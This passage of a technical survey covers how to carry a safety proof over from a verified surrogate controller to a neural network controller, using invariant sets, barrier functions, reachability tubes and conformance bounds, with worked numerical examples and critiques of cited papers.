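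The proof is by induction on the time step. The first state x₀ is in S by assumption. Suppose x_k is in S, and let e = f(x_k) − g(x_k). By condition 3, |e| ≤ ε. The network's action is g(x_k) + e, so the next state is F(x_k, g(x_k) + e, w_k), which is in S by condition 2. Every x_k is therefore in S, and so is safe by condition 1.

This argument isn't circular, even though the deviation bound holds only in S and the state stays in S only because of the bound. Neither condition 2 nor condition 3 assumes that the network keeps the state in S. Condition 2 doesn't involve the network, and condition 3 compares two functions on a fixed set, which an engineer can check without running either controller. The induction applies the bound only at x_k, which is already known to be in S, and uses it to show that x_{k+1} is in S too.

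Condition 3 has to hold on all of S, not only along the surrogate's trajectories. Otherwise the induction fails as soon as the network drives the system to a state the engineer didn't check, as happened in the earlier example of the cart in gusts.

*Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation* (Wang, Weng and Daniel, 2019) uses the same reasoning without a surrogate. For a stable linear plant, the paper first shows that the network's output stays within some limit ū whenever its input stays within a limit ȳ. It then shows that the plant keeps the network's input within ȳ under any control inputs within ū and any allowed disturbances. This amounts to using a surrogate that always outputs zero and treating the network's entire output as deviation.

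To check the plant, Wang, Weng and Daniel add up its responses to all past inputs. In the loop x⁺ = 0.5x + u + w, a unit input moves the state by 1, then 0.5, then 0.25 and so on, for a total of 2. If the plant starts at zero, the disturbance is at most w̄ and the input is at most ū, the state stays within ȳ when 2w̄ + 2ū ≤ ȳ. For x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w the responses grow, so the total is infinite. The surrogate −0.7x stabilises this plant and makes the total finite, and the engineer then treats the rest of the network's action as a disturbance. Wang, Weng and Daniel also extend their theorem to unstable plants.

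Their result shows an advantage of bounding a controller's output on a set. The older approach they compare against requires the action never to exceed a constant γ times the measurement, which is usually a loose bound for a network. On a cart-pole, the set-based method certified robustness about five times better. It also works for controllers whose output jumps, and the transfer theorem also doesn't require f or g to be continuous.

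### How much deviation the example tolerates

With the network in control, the example's closed loop is x⁺ = 0.5x + e + w, where |e| ≤ ε and |w| ≤ 0.1. From an interval |x| ≤ s, the furthest the next state can get from zero is 0.5s + ε + 0.1. The interval is robust invariant exactly when this is at most s, which means

s ≥ 0.2 + 2ε.

The smallest invariant interval therefore has radius 0.2 + 2ε. The ε term is doubled because the effect of a deviation halves at each step, and ε + ε/2 + ε/4 + ... = 2ε. The safe set |x| ≤ 1 is invariant as long as 0.5 + ε + 0.1 ≤ 1, so the surrogate tolerates any deviation up to ε = 0.4. At that value, the smallest invariant interval equals the safe set.

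The tolerance depends heavily on the surrogate. With u = −0.3x, the loop would be x⁺ = 0.9x + w, whose smallest invariant interval has radius 1. That surrogate is provably safe, but the proof has no margin, so the theorem could not cover any network that differs from it. With u = −1.2x, which cancels the state, the tolerance would be 0.9. A designer choosing between surrogates should therefore compare each one's margin with its distance from the network, since the surrogate closest to the network may not give the best proof.

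No argument that uses only ε could improve on 0.4. A network that adds 0.41 to the surrogate's action when x is positive, and subtracts it when x is negative, can move the plant from x = 1 to 0.5 + 0.41 + 0.1 = 1.01.

Other networks exceed the tolerance but are still safe. Suppose the network is f(x) = −1.2x while the surrogate is still −0.7x. The deviation is −0.5x, which reaches 0.5 in size at the edge of the safe set, so the theorem doesn't apply. But the network's loop is x⁺ = w, which stays within 0.1 of zero after one step. The deviation always pushes the plant towards the centre, but ε measures only its size. Shrinking S doesn't help, because the deviation bound on |x| ≤ s is 0.5s, and the condition s ≥ 0.2 + 2 × 0.5s fails for every s.

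When the deviation is smaller near the centre, the engineer has to choose S and ε together. Suppose the deviation is 0.3x². The engineer can start with the surrogate's own interval, |x| ≤ 0.2, where the deviation is at most 0.012. The theorem then requires an interval of radius 0.224. On that interval the deviation reaches about 0.015, which requires a radius of 0.230. With repeated calculation, the radius converges to about 0.2324. Rounding up to 0.24 gives a valid S, since the deviation there is at most 0.0173 and 0.12 + 0.0173 + 0.1 = 0.2373. With a small starting set, the network's behaviour outside it doesn't matter, but the guarantee covers only systems that start inside it.

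### Barrier functions

Some safety proofs use a barrier function instead of working with a set directly. A barrier function h assigns a number to each state. The number is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. Suppose the engineer has shown that the surrogate always moves the plant from a safe state to one where h is at least m:

h(F(x, g(x), w)) ≥ m for every safe x and every w in W.

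The network's next state is within L_u ε of the surrogate's. If L_h is the Lipschitz constant of h, the value of h there is lower by at most L_h L_u ε. The network therefore stays safe if

m ≥ L_h L_u ε.

In the example, let h(x) = 1 − |x|. Both Lipschitz constants are 1. From any safe state, the surrogate moves the plant to a state with |x| ≤ 0.6, so m = 0.4 and the tolerated deviation is again 0.4. The barrier form is convenient when S has a complicated shape, because the engineer only has to compare two numbers. But it can be more conservative, because it multiplies two worst cases that may occur at different states or in different directions.

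In continuous time, the condition concerns the rate at which h changes. Mestres, Cortés and Sontag (2025), in *Universal Formulas for Safe Control and Their Neural Network Approximations*, consider plants of the form ẋ = a(x) + b(x)u, where ẋ is the rate of change of the state. A controller keeps such a plant in the safe set if its action satisfies

∇h(x)·(a(x) + b(x)u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

at every safe state. The first term is the rate of change of h, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The controller may let h fall while the plant is well inside the safe set, but must stop the fall at the boundary. Replacing the surrogate's action with the network's changes the left-hand side by at most |b(x)ᵀ∇h(x)| ε, so this is the margin the surrogate needs at x. The required margin varies from state to state and is zero wherever the control input has no immediate effect on h.

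### Surrogates with no margin

A surrogate may satisfy its barrier condition with no margin, for example when an optimisation picks the smallest control action that meets the condition. Even a small deviation by the network can then push the plant out of the safe set, but input-to-state safety bounds how far. The plant stays in a larger set, which grows with ε and approaches the original as ε goes to zero.

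In discrete time, suppose the surrogate satisfies h(x⁺) ≥ λh(x) for some λ between 0 and 1. Under the network this becomes

h(x⁺) ≥ λh(x) − L_h L_u ε.

If h(x) is at least −L_h L_u ε/(1 − λ), the right-hand side is also at least that value. So if the plant starts with h ≥ 0, h never falls below −L_h L_u ε/(1 − λ).

In the example, let h(x) = 0.2 − |x|, which is nonnegative exactly on the surrogate's smallest invariant interval. The surrogate satisfies the condition with λ = 0.5 and has no margin at x = 0.2. The formula gives h ≥ −2ε under the network, so |x| ≤ 0.2 + 2ε, the same interval as before. Both the barrier condition and the deviation bound have to hold throughout this larger interval.

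Such a guarantee is useful only if the larger set still contains no unsafe states. If the plant must stay within |x| ≤ 0.25, the deviation can be at most 0.025. The designer therefore has to choose a barrier for the surrogate that leaves a margin inside the true limits.

Mestres and colleagues invoke input-to-state safety for networks that approximate a particular controller. At each state, this controller minimises a convex function to satisfy any number of stability and safety conditions at once, and the network replaces that computation to save time. They note that the loop is close to safe if the network stays within a fixed distance of the controller and the barrier function is of a suitable kind. They don't compute that distance for the networks they train.

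In one simulation by Mestres and colleagues, a point moves across a plane towards the origin, past three round obstacles. Under the network, it avoided the obstacles from each of the chosen starting points and stopped close to the origin, whereas under the exact controller it converged to the origin. For a strict guarantee, they point to networks whose final layer projects the action onto the set of actions that satisfy all the conditions. These networks need no margin, but the controller is no longer smooth.

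### Computing the invariant set

In one dimension, an invariant set is an interval, and a single inequality determines its size. With more state variables, the engineer needs an algorithm to compute the set. The standard methods apply to a linear plant with a linear surrogate g(x) = Kx. The closed loop is then x⁺ = Mx + d, where M = A + BK and d lies in the inflated disturbance set D = W ⊕ BE.

One option is to compute the largest invariant set inside the safe set, which gives the network the most starting states. Kolmanovsky and Gilbert (1998), in *Theory and computation of disturbance invariant sets for discrete-time linear systems*, developed the theory of these sets using the Pontryagin difference. The procedure starts with the whole safe set, S₀, and repeatedly removes every state from which some disturbance leads outside what is left:

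S_{k+1} = {x in S_k : Mx is in S_k ⊖ D}.

When a round removes nothing, the remaining set is the largest robust invariant set. In the example, if ε is at most 0.4, the first round removes nothing. If ε is 0.45, the interval's radius falls from 1 to 0.9, then 0.7, then 0.3, and the next round removes everything.

The smallest invariant set is useful for a different reason. It shows how tightly the network confines the plant in the long run, and the deviation bound has to hold on fewer states. It contains every state that disturbances can produce starting from zero, which is the sum

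D ⊕ MD ⊕ M²D ⊕ …

This sum usually has infinitely many terms. Rakovic, Kerrigan and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant approximations of the minimal robust positively invariant set*, showed how to stop early without losing invariance. The engineer finds an s for which M^s D fits inside αD, for some α below 1, then adds the first s terms and enlarges the result by a factor of 1/(1 − α) to make up for the missing ones. The resulting set is invariant and contains the smallest invariant set, and using more terms brings the two as close together as the engineer likes. In the example, MD is half of D, so one term is enough with α = 0.5. The method gives 2D, an interval of radius 0.2 + 2ε, which is exactly the smallest invariant set.

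For the sled, the precise disturbance set BE gives a smaller invariant set than the square does. Suppose the surrogate is u = −(p + 1.5v), which brings an undisturbed sled to rest at the origin in two steps. Then M² = 0, so the sum ends after two terms. With ε = 0.1 and no other disturbance, the smallest invariant set built from BE extends 0.1 metres in position and 0.2 metres per second in speed. With the square in place of BE, it extends 0.175 metres and 0.25 metres per second, and its area is 3.25 times as large. If the track ended 0.15 metres either side of the origin, the proof would succeed only with BE.

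Sets computed in this way can have many faces, because each new term may add more. Trodden (2015), in *A One-step Approach to Computing a Polytopic Robust Positively Invariant Set*, fixes the directions of the faces in advance and finds the smallest invariant set with such faces by solving a single linear program. In the one-dimensional example, the directions are left and right, and the program minimises s subject to 0.5s + ε + 0.1 ≤ s. The engineer controls the set's complexity by choosing the directions, but a poor choice makes the set larger than necessary.

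If the plant's parameters are uncertain, M may change from step to step. In *On the Minimal Robust Positively Invariant Set for Linear Difference Inclusions*, Kouramas, Raković and colleagues extend the outer approximation to this case, provided that the loop without disturbances is stable no matter how M changes.

### A threshold for ReLU controllers

In *Robust stabilization of polytopic systems via fast and reliable neural network-based approximations*, Fabiani and Goulart (2022) turn these ideas into a single test on a network's worst deviation. Their plants are linear with uncertain matrices, and the surrogate is a traditional controller that is safe but either slow to compute or memory-intensive. A small ReLU network imitates the surrogate and replaces it on the machine.

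They start from a polyhedral invariant set S around the origin and measure each state by Ψ(x), the factor by which S must be scaled for x to lie on its boundary. The value is 0 at the origin and 1 on the boundary of S. The surrogate reduces Ψ to at most λ times its previous value at every step, where λ is below 1. The deviation can add at most τε, where the constant τ depends on the plant's input matrices and the shape of S. Under the network, therefore,

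Ψ(x⁺) ≤ λΨ(x) + τε.

A copy of S scaled by b is robust invariant if b > τε/(1 − λ). To guarantee a speed of convergence too, the designer chooses a rate ρ between λ and 1 and checks that

ε < (ρ − λ)/τ.

If the network passes, the system's state never leaves S and eventually enters a smaller copy of S. Until then, each step reduces Ψ to at most ρ times its previous value. A ρ close to 1 allows larger deviations but guarantees only slow convergence. Without its disturbance w, the one-dimensional example has λ = 0.5 and τ = 1, so the threshold approaches 0.5 as ρ approaches 1. The disturbance of 0.1 accounts for the difference from 0.4.

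Fabiani and Goulart tested ten examples from the literature, each with two state variables and one control input, using ρ = 0.9999. The networks were tiny, with two hidden layers of two to four neurons. All ten passed. They computed the worst deviation exactly with a mixed-integer program, and it was always below 9% of the threshold. In one case it was 0.0059 against a threshold of 0.0726. The networks eventually confine the plant to sets about 1% to 9% as wide as S.

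The earlier paper, *Reliably-stabilizing piecewise-affine neural network controllers*, derives a similar threshold for networks that imitate an MPC. It replaces Ψ with the MPC's optimal cost V, which also falls by a fixed factor at every step, and S with the largest set of the form V(x) ≤ c that satisfies the constraints. If V falls to at most γ times its previous value and has Lipschitz constant L_V, the test is

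ε < (ρ − γ)c/(κL_V),

where κ accounts for the size of B and the choice of norm. The experiments used two to four masses connected by springs and dampers, with four to eight state variables and up to three control inputs. All six networks passed this test. The closest had a worst deviation of 0.283 against a threshold of 1.

These results are weaker evidence than they look. In two of the six cases the thresholds were 1.52 and 1.78, although each control input only ranges from −1 to 1. A network that always output zero would differ from the MPC by at most 1, so it would also pass. Such large thresholds are legitimate because springs and dampers bring the masses to rest without any control, but they made the test easy to pass. The thresholds also depend on c and L_V, which Fabiani and Goulart estimated numerically. If the estimate of L_V was too low, the threshold was too high, so calculating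 ε exactly doesn't make the whole certificate exact.

A bound on the size of the deviation can only show that the plant ends up near the origin, because a constant error can keep pushing it away. To prove that the plant converges to the origin, the paper also tests the Lipschitz constant of f − g. In the one-dimensional example without w, if the deviation is at most ℓ|x|, then |x⁺| ≤ (0.5 + ℓ)|x|, so the state converges to zero whenever ℓ is below 0.5.

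Four of the six networks passed the second test. One of the two that failed had a Lipschitz constant of 1.49, while the test's limit was 0.14. Yet in simulations from 1,000 starting states, the trajectories of all six networks nearly coincided with the MPC's. The tests are sufficient conditions, so failing one does not show that a network is unsafe.

### Polynomials in place of a network

In those experiments the surrogate existed first and the network imitated it. The theorem also applies when the engineer builds the surrogate only for the proof. In *Cocktail*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021) do this with Bernstein polynomials, which are computed from a function's values on a regular grid. They divide the safe region into cells, replace the network with one polynomial per cell and bound the error in each. They take the largest bound as ε and add it to the disturbance set with a Minkowski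 sum. The plant in their main example is also polynomial, so an existing method for switched polynomial systems can compute a robust invariant set.

That example is the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two state variables and a disturbance of up to 0.05 per step. The plant multiplies the control input by the time step, which is also 0.05, before adding it to the state. An error of ε in the action therefore shifts the state by 0.05ε, so an error of 1 would double the maximum disturbance. Using the largest error for every cell is valid but looser than necessary, because the induction only needs a bound that holds at the current state. With a separate bound for each cell, the proof would have to allow for large errors only where the polynomial fits badly.

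The experiment compared two networks trained to imitate the same controller, which was itself a learned mixture of two others. One training method minimised only the imitation error. The other also penalised large weights and trained the network on slightly perturbed states, which reduced its Lipschitz constant from 20.5 to 7.6. The networks stayed safe in 98.4% and 98.8% of simulations from 500 random starting states, but computing the invariant set took around 11 hours for the steeper network and about 32 minutes for the smoother one. The steeper network's set was also more conservative, because its deviation bound was slightly larger even with higher-degree polynomials.

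A standard error bound helps explain the difference. For a function of one variable on an interval of length 1 with Lipschitz constant L, the Bernstein polynomial of degree d has an error of at most L/(2√d). To guarantee the same error, a function with L = 20.5 therefore needs either a degree about seven times as high as one with L = 7.6, or smaller cells.

As a check, Wang, Huang and colleagues simulated the smoother network from 1,500 starting states in its invariant set, and all the trajectories were safe. The set can't cover the whole safe region, since about 1% of the random starting states there led to failures. For the case in which noise or an attacker alters the state that the network receives, they relied on simulations because they could not reduce the approximation error enough in a reasonable time to obtain an accurate proof.

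## Tubes and shrunken safe regions over a finite horizon

An invariant set keeps the plant safe forever, but some tasks, such as a rocket landing or an emergency stop, end after a known time. For these tasks, an engineer can compute a tube, which is the sequence of the surrogate's reachable sets R₀, R₁, R₂, … at each step. The surrogate is safe up to the last step if every set lies inside the safe set S. To transfer this result to the network, the engineer needs to know how far outside the tube the network can take the plant.

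### Two forms of the same test

Suppose that at step k the network's state is always within a distance ρ of some state in R_k. The network's state then lies in R_k ⊕ B, where B is the ball of radius ρ around zero. The engineer can enlarge the reachable set and check that it still fits in the safe set,

R_k ⊕ B ⊆ S,

or shrink the safe set and check that it still contains the reachable set,

R_k ⊆ S ⊖ B.

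The two tests are equivalent for sets of any shape. Both require that r + b lie in S for every r in R_k and every b in B, the second by the definition of the Pontryagin difference.

In the example x⁺ = 1.2x + u + w, a plant that starts in |x| ≤ 0.2 stays there under the surrogate u = −0.7x. The safe set is |x| ≤ 1. With ρ = 0.5, the enlarged interval |x| ≤ 0.7 fits in the safe set, and the original interval fits in the shrunken safe set |x| ≤ 0.5. Both tests succeed exactly when ρ is at most 0.8, the distance from the original interval to the edge of the safe set.

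An engineer who already has the surrogate's tube can enlarge it without running the verifier again, while one who has not yet verified the surrogate can shrink S first and use an ordinary verifier. If the possible distance changes over time, each step gets its own ρ_k.

### Adding the deviation at every step

One way to find out where the network can take the plant is to compute a new tube that allows for the deviation at each step. It starts from the same set as the old one, and each later set contains every state

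F(x, g(x) + e, w)

that the plant can reach from a state x in the current set, with w in W and |e| ≤ ε. By the same induction as in the transfer theorem, the network's state stays in this tube if the deviation bound holds on each set in it. In the example with ε = 0.05, the tube starts with radius 0.2 and the next radius is half the current one plus 0.15. The radius grows to 0.25, 0.275 and 0.2875, and never exceeds 0.3.

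The alternative is to keep the surrogate's original tube and enlarge each set afterwards by a distance ρ_k. This distance bounds the gap between the network's trajectory and the surrogate's when both start at the same state and are subject to the same gusts. An engineer can then reuse a finished proof, but needs a bound on how fast the trajectories separate.

Xiang and Shao (2023), in *Safety Verification of Neural Network Control Systems Using Guaranteed Neural Network Model*, use a smaller network as the surrogate and add the deviation at every step. To bound the surrogate's output error, they combine the two networks into one that outputs their difference, and run a reachability tool on it. Because the smaller network has fewer layers, they add layers that copy their input to make up for the missing ones.

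Xiang and Shao's example is a cruise controller that must keep a safe distance when the car in front brakes. The original network has five hidden layers of 20 neurons, and the reduced one has two layers of five. The reduced network's output error was 1.0234, about half the lead car's braking command. Computing the tube for three seconds of driving, or 300 control steps, took 12.355 seconds with the original network and 1.099 seconds with the reduced one. They treat calculating the output error as a separate, one-off step.

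The published algorithm mistakenly enlarges the set of control inputs by half the output error instead of the full error. If the reduced network always outputs 0 and the original always outputs 1, the error is 1, but {0} enlarged by 0.5 does not contain 1. The reduced network's tube did enclose the tube computed directly for the original network, but the algorithm doesn't guarantee this.

The algorithm also gives the plant verifier a set of states and a set of control inputs without recording which input belongs to which state. In the one-dimensional example, losing this pairing would ruin the proof almost immediately. From |x| ≤ 0.2, the surrogate's inputs range from −0.14 to 0.14. If any state could be paired with any of these inputs, the state could reach 1.2 × 0.2 + 0.14 + 0.15 = 0.53 after one step and about 1.16 after two, while the true limit after two steps is 0.275.

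### When the controllers receive different states

Habeeb, Gupta and Prabhakar (2024), in *Approximate Conformance Checking for Closed-Loop Systems With Neural Network Controllers*, develop the other approach, which adds a distance between trajectories afterwards. They consider a network that engineers retrain as new data arrive. The old version, already proved safe, serves as the surrogate for the new one. If the old version's reachable set is further from the unsafe states than the two versions' trajectories can drift apart, the new version is safe too.

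An ordinary deviation bound alone does not limit this drift, because it compares the controllers only at the same state. The network and the surrogate start from the same state, but their first actions differ slightly, so they receive different states at the second step. Suppose both controllers switch from full left to full right at x = 0, and their outputs never differ by more than 0.01 at the same state. If the first step leaves one plant just left of zero and the other just right of it, the controllers' next actions will be almost opposite.

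The step-by-step tube doesn't have this problem because it compares both controllers at the network's state, where the verifier has already computed what the surrogate would do.

Habeeb and colleagues therefore use a stronger condition. Two controllers are (L, ε)-conformant on a region if

‖f(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ ≤ L‖x₁ − x₂‖ + ε

for all x₁ and x₂ in it. When x₁ = x₂, this is the ordinary deviation bound. An engineer who already has that bound and a Lipschitz constant L_g for the surrogate gets conformance without further work, since

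‖f(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ ≤ ‖f(x₁) − g(x₁)‖ + ‖g(x₁) − g(x₂)‖ ≤ ε + L_g‖x₁ − x₂‖.

In the one-dimensional example, any network within ε of the surrogate is (0.7, ε)-conformant to it.

The condition also limits jumps in f and g. If x₁ and x₂ are very close, f(x₁) and f(x₂) are both within about ε of g(x₂), so f can jump by at most about 2ε, and the same is true of g. A decision tree whose action changes sharply between leaves can therefore satisfy the condition only with a large ε.

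### Checking conformance with a merged network

To check conformance, Habeeb and colleagues merge the two networks into one that takes a pair of states as input and outputs the distance δ between the states and the distance γ between the controllers' actions. The networks are conformant if no pair of states in the region gives γ ≥ Lδ + ε. This is a standard question for a neural network verifier, and they use nnenum.

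The merged network has to compute distances using only ReLUs. For two numbers a and b, it adds ReLU(a − b) and ReLU(b − a). One of these is zero and the other is |a − b|. The distance is the sum of these absolute differences over all coordinates. The distance between the states is ready after two layers, so the network copies it through the remaining layers to the output. The ReLUs in those layers leave the distance unchanged because it is never negative.

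Comparing pairs of states doubles the number of inputs to the verification problem. In the experiments, nnenum usually disproved conformance within seconds, since one violating pair of states is enough. Proving conformance took longer, and the time rose with the size of the merged network. For eight pairs of aircraft collision-avoidance networks, each with three inputs and five hidden layers of 20 neurons, every check finished within a second.

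### How far the trajectories can separate

For a linear plant x⁺ = Ax + Bu, let d_k be the distance between the two trajectories at step k. The plant multiplies the existing distance by at most ‖A‖. The two control inputs differ by at most Ld_k + ε, which moves the states apart by at most ‖B‖ times as much. Therefore

d_{k+1} ≤ ‖A‖d_k + ‖B‖(Ld_k + ε) = hd_k + ‖B‖ε, where h = ‖A‖ + ‖B‖L.

The trajectories start together, so d₀ = 0. Repeating the calculation gives a geometric series, whose sum is

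d_k ≤ ‖B‖ε(h^k − 1)/(h − 1).

If h = 1, the bound is ‖B‖εk. If h is below 1, the distance is at most ‖B‖ε/(1 − h), however long the system runs. Gusts that only add to the next state don't change these bounds, because they cancel when both trajectories are subject to the same gusts.

Habeeb and colleagues tested this bound on a simulated rocket landing. The state is the rocket's height and downward speed, and the controller sets the thrust every 0.001 seconds. They trained five networks and compared them in pairs, starting each time from a height of 60 and a speed of 40. For this plant, ‖A‖ = 1.001 and ‖B‖ = 0.1. With L = 1 and ε = 2, h is 1.101 and the bound after ten steps is 3.20. They also tried a modified plant with ‖A‖ = 0.801, which lowers h to 0.901 and the ten-step bound to 1.3079.

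The measured distances were considerably smaller than the bound in every comparison, especially for the first plant. This gap matters more over longer periods, since ten steps last only a hundredth of a second. After 100 steps, the formula gives a bound of about 30,000 for the first plant, although the rocket starts at a height of only 60. For the modified plant, the bound never exceeds 2.02.

No choice of L can help with the first plant, because ‖A‖ alone is above 1. For other plants, the same two networks can satisfy the condition with several combinations of L and ε. In an experiment with a stable plant, the smallest L gave the tightest bound. Habeeb and colleagues acknowledge the large gap between theory and measurement. They explain how to use the bound to transfer a safety proof but do not transfer one in their experiments.

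### Growth and contraction

The one-dimensional example shows where the excess comes from. Here ‖A‖ = 1.2, ‖B‖ = 1 and L = 0.7, so h = 1.9. Let ε = 0.05, and let d be the signed difference between the network's state and the surrogate's state. Its exact equation is

d⁺ = 1.2d − 0.7d + e = 0.5d + e, with |e| ≤ 0.05.

The plant multiplies the difference by 1.2, and the surrogate's feedback subtracts 0.7 times the difference. Habeeb and colleagues' bound takes absolute values before combining the two effects, so it adds the 0.7 instead of subtracting it and loses the cancellation that makes the loop stable.

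| Step | Bound with h = 1.9 | Bound with factor 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.145 | 0.075 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.088 |
| 4 | 0.67 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 1.32 | 0.097 |
| 10 | 34 | 0.0999 |

Starting from |x| ≤ 0.2, the surrogate keeps a safety margin of 0.8, so the first bound proves the network safe for four steps but not for the fifth. The second bound stays below 0.1 at every step. Adding 0.1 to the surrogate's radius of 0.2 gives 0.3, which is also the limit of the step-by-step tube.

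The factor 0.5 is the closed loop's contraction factor. In general, let λ be the largest factor by which one step under the surrogate can multiply the distance between two states that meet the same disturbance. With L_u as the plant's Lipschitz constant in the control input, the distance satisfies

d_{k+1} ≤ λd_k + L_u ε,

so if λ is below 1, it never exceeds L_u ε/(1 − λ). To use this bound, the engineer must analyse the plant and surrogate together.

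With more than one state variable, λ also depends on how the engineer measures distance. The surrogate for the sled on its frictionless track, u = −(p + 1.5v), removes any difference within two steps. But if distance means the largest difference in any coordinate, a difference of (1, 1) in position and speed becomes (0.75, −1.5) after one step, so λ is 1.5. With ε = 0.1, the contraction formula then gives a bound of 11.3 after ten steps. The formula that treats plant and feedback separately, with h = 4.5, gives about 97,000. The network's sled actually stays within 0.1 metres and 0.2 metres per second of the surrogate's.

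A better measure of distance solves the problem. If we define the size of a difference (p, v) as |2p + v| + 2|p|, the sled's loop at least halves it at every step, so λ is 0.5. The resulting bound is 0.3 metres in position and 0.6 metres per second in speed, which is three times the true limit but holds forever. Every stable linear loop has some measure with λ below 1.

### Tubes around a single path

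Control engineers also use tubes that consist of one path and one set. The path x̄₀, x̄₁, x̄₂, … is what a plant with no gusts would do under the surrogate. The real state x differs from it by z = x − x̄. For a linear plant and surrogate, this difference follows

z⁺ = Mz + d,

where M is the closed-loop matrix and d contains both the gust and the effect of the network's deviation. Let Z be a robust invariant set for this equation. If z starts in Z, the real state is always in x̄_k ⊕ Z. The network is safe if every point on the path lies in S ⊖ Z.

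In the one-dimensional example with ε = 0.05, Z is the set |z| ≤ 0.3 and the path must stay within |x̄| ≤ 0.7. A plant that starts at x = 1 is covered, because the path may start at 0.7, within 0.3 of the real state. The next point on the path is 0.35, so the tube at that step contains the states from 0.05 to 0.65.

If a tube starts with no uncertainty, its radius grows from 0 to 0.15, then to 0.225, and approaches 0.3. For a path that starts at 1, the next set runs from 0.35 to 0.65. The fixed set is therefore wider than necessary in the early steps, but the engineer only has to compute it once. This is useful in predictive control, where a planner repeatedly searches for a new path inside tightened constraints.

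### Continuous time

When time is continuous, Grönwall's inequality takes the place of the geometric series. Suppose the distance D between the trajectories starts at zero and its rate of change is at most cD + ℓε, where ℓ is the largest effect of one unit of control on the state's rate of change. Then

D(t) ≤ ℓε(e^{ct} − 1)/c.

The bound again depends on whether c includes the cancellation. For the plant ẋ = 0.2x + u with the surrogate −0.7x, adding the magnitudes of the two coefficients gives c = 0.9. With ε = 0.05, the bound is 4.9 after five seconds. But the closed loop is ẋ = −0.5x, so any two trajectories approach each other at an exponential rate of 0.5. With c = −0.5, the bound never exceeds 0.1. This signed rate is called the one-sided Lipschitz constant. An ordinary Lipschitz constant can't be negative, so it can't be used to show that trajectories approach each other.

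Ajeyemi, Jafarpour and Dall'Anese (2025), in *Neural Network-assisted Interval Reachability for Systems with Control Barrier Function-Based Safe Controllers*, use a bound of this kind, but with the neural network as the surrogate for the original controller. That controller solves an optimisation problem at every instant to satisfy barrier conditions. It keeps the plant safe but can leave it stuck behind an obstacle, and they want to predict this while the system is running. Solving the optimisation problem repeatedly is slow, so they train a network to imitate the controller and analyse the network instead.

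The method encloses the network's reachable states in a box whose lower and upper corners evolve as a single trajectory of a larger system. It then adds a ball to the box to cover the distance between the two controllers' trajectories. In a test with a point moving around a circular obstacle, computing the boxes from 12 starting sets took about 2.15 seconds, and adding the balls took about 0.02 seconds.

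The deviation bounds in this test and a second one were 0.19 and 0.26, the largest errors from training on grids of 99,472 and 91,326 points. There is no proof that these bounds hold between the grid points.

The theorem's proof also has a gap. Ajeyemi and colleagues enclose the network between two parallel linear functions and calculate c from their slope, which ignores how the network varies between them. Suppose the plant is ẋ = u, and the network's output N(x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.1 at x = 0.1, then falls back to 0 at x = 0.2. The constants 0 and 0.1 enclose the network and have slope zero, so the theorem would limit the distance between the trajectories to εt. If the plant starts at x = 0, the network keeps it there. A controller that outputs N(x) + 0.01 moves it to 0.064 in two seconds, which exceeds the theorem's limit of 0.02. One could repair the proof by using the growth rate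 of the whole closed loop.

### Keeping close to a reference model

*Validation of Neural Network Controllers for Uncertain Systems Using the Keep-Close Approach* (Zenati and Aouf, 2026) compares the network's control loop with a linear reference model under a trusted controller. Unlike the methods above, this one also allows the real plant to differ from the model, for example because the model simplifies friction or air resistance.

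If x is the real state and x̂ the reference state, the two control inputs differ by

f(x) − g(x̂) = [f(x) − f(x̂)] + [f(x̂) − g(x̂)].

The second bracket is the deviation at the reference state, which the engineer can study without knowing which states the plant will reach under the network. The first bracket is the network's response to being away from the reference state. Zenati and Aouf write it as a matrix Λ of the network's slopes multiplied by x − x̂. This difference then evolves according to A + BΛ, which keeps the cancellation between plant and feedback. The remaining nonlinear terms enter through integral quadratic constraints, inequalities that limit how a term's output relates to its input over time.

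An optimisation program then computes one of two bounds. γ limits the square root of the squared error integrated over time, relative to the same measure of the reference signals. σ limits the largest error at any instant, relative to that same measure of the reference signals. Safety usually depends on the largest error, because a vehicle can hit an obstacle during a brief deviation. An error of 1 metre that lasts a ten-thousandth of a second contributes only 0.01 to the error measure that γ limits.

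Zenati and Aouf report only γ for their two case studies. For a one-joint robot arm, γ is 0.04009. For a simulated Apollo lander descending on Mars, the values correspond to relative errors of 9.88% to 19.92% in the three position coordinates and 1.19% to 2.44% in the velocities. For the arm, they draw a band around the reference trajectory as though γ limited the error at every instant, but the theorem does not imply this. Although the simulated trajectories stayed inside the band, guaranteeing this at every instant would require σ.

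### Closeness that does not accumulate

Approximate simulation relations are a stronger condition than a distance bound that grows with time. *Transfer Learning for Control Systems via Neural Simulation Relations* (Nadali, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses them to transfer controllers from one system to another, such as from a simulator to a real vehicle. A simulation relation is a set of pairs of states, one from each system. The outputs in each pair must be within ε of each other, where ε is now a distance between outputs. From each pair, for any control input to the first system, some input to the second must lead to another pair in the set. If the two systems start in such a pair, their outputs can therefore stay within ε forever.

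Nadali and colleagues can choose the second system's input to keep the two systems close, but an engineer comparing two finished controllers on the same plant cannot, because the controllers already determine both inputs. Habeeb and colleagues consider the related notion of approximate bisimulation too strong for this purpose because it would require two networks to give outputs within ε of each other whenever their inputs are within ε. Their own condition allows the distance to grow.

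The requirement is easier to meet when the surrogate's closed loop contracts. In the one-dimensional example with a deviation of up to 0.05, the allowed pairs can be all pairs of states at most 0.1 apart. After one step under the same gust, the two states are at most 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.05 = 0.1 apart, so they still form an allowed pair. In general, a distance r works if λr + L_u ε ≤ r, where ε is the deviation bound. This is the condition for a robust invariant set, applied to the difference between the two trajectories. A finite-horizon proof does not need such a set, but without one its distance bound may grow at every step.

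## Decision trees and programs: jumps, leaves and discrete actions

A decision tree's action can jump at the split between two leaves, so the covering formula can't bound its deviation from the network. The transfer theorem still applies, since it doesn't require either controller to be continuous.

Jumps also limit how closely a tree can follow a network. If the tree's action jumps by J at a split and the network is continuous, the network's action is almost the same on both sides, so the deviation must reach at least J/2 on one side.

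Programs with branches behave in the same way. Each path through the branches covers a region of states and computes one formula there. A formula can also jump without any branch. Cyranka, Church and Lessard, in *Worrisome Properties of Neural Network Controllers and Their Symbolic Representations* (2023), examine a pendulum controller with the torque

−7.08 sin θ − (13.39 sin θ + 3.12ω)/cos θ + 0.27,

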